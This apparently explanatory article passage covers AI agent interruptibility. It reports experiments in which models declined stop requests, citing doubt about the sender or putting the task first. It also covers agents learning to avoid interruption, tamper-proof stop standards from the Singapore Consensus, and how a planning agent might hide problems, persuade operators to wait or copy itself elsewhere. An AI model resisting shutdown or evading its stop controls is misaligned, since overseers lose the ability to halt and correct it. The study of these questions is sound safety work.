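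On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason for not complying was doubt about the sender, at 39%, and in 22% of non-compliant responses the model put the task first. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 18.5% of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so some were probably mistakes about how to answer. Another model categorized the stated reasons, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these do not establish the real motive.

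The timing of the request had opposite effects in different settings. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, where models more often said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it called the request suspicious less often.

The designer chooses the response probability θ, and chance alone decides which signals the agent ignores. A language model's response depends on its task, the stated reason and how much work remains, so a 3.6% failure rate should not be read as a θ of 96.4%. The experiment tested only finished models, so it did not measure whether interruptions during training affected them.

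### Keeping the stop outside the agent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets a standard of interruptibility that rules out any tampering with the stop mechanism, so it does not rely on the agent's willingness to stop. Its companion report on AI agents recommends responses ranging from slowing an agent down to isolating it and finally terminating it. The report also makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for undoing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary, since stopping an agent does not restore files it has deleted.

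A stop of this kind would have worked on every model in ShutdownMod, however the model reasoned about the request, but it would not prevent interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. If engineers give a Sarsa robot a switch that it cannot reach or override, operators can always stop the robot, so it meets the Singapore standard. Its updates still teach it to avoid the places where they stop it.

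Even if a switch is tamper-proof, people still have to decide when to press it. A planning agent that cannot touch the switch may still hide a problem, persuade its operators to wait, or start a copy of itself on another machine. The companion report describes controls for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The report does not settle what to do about an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it but pursues the wrong goal.
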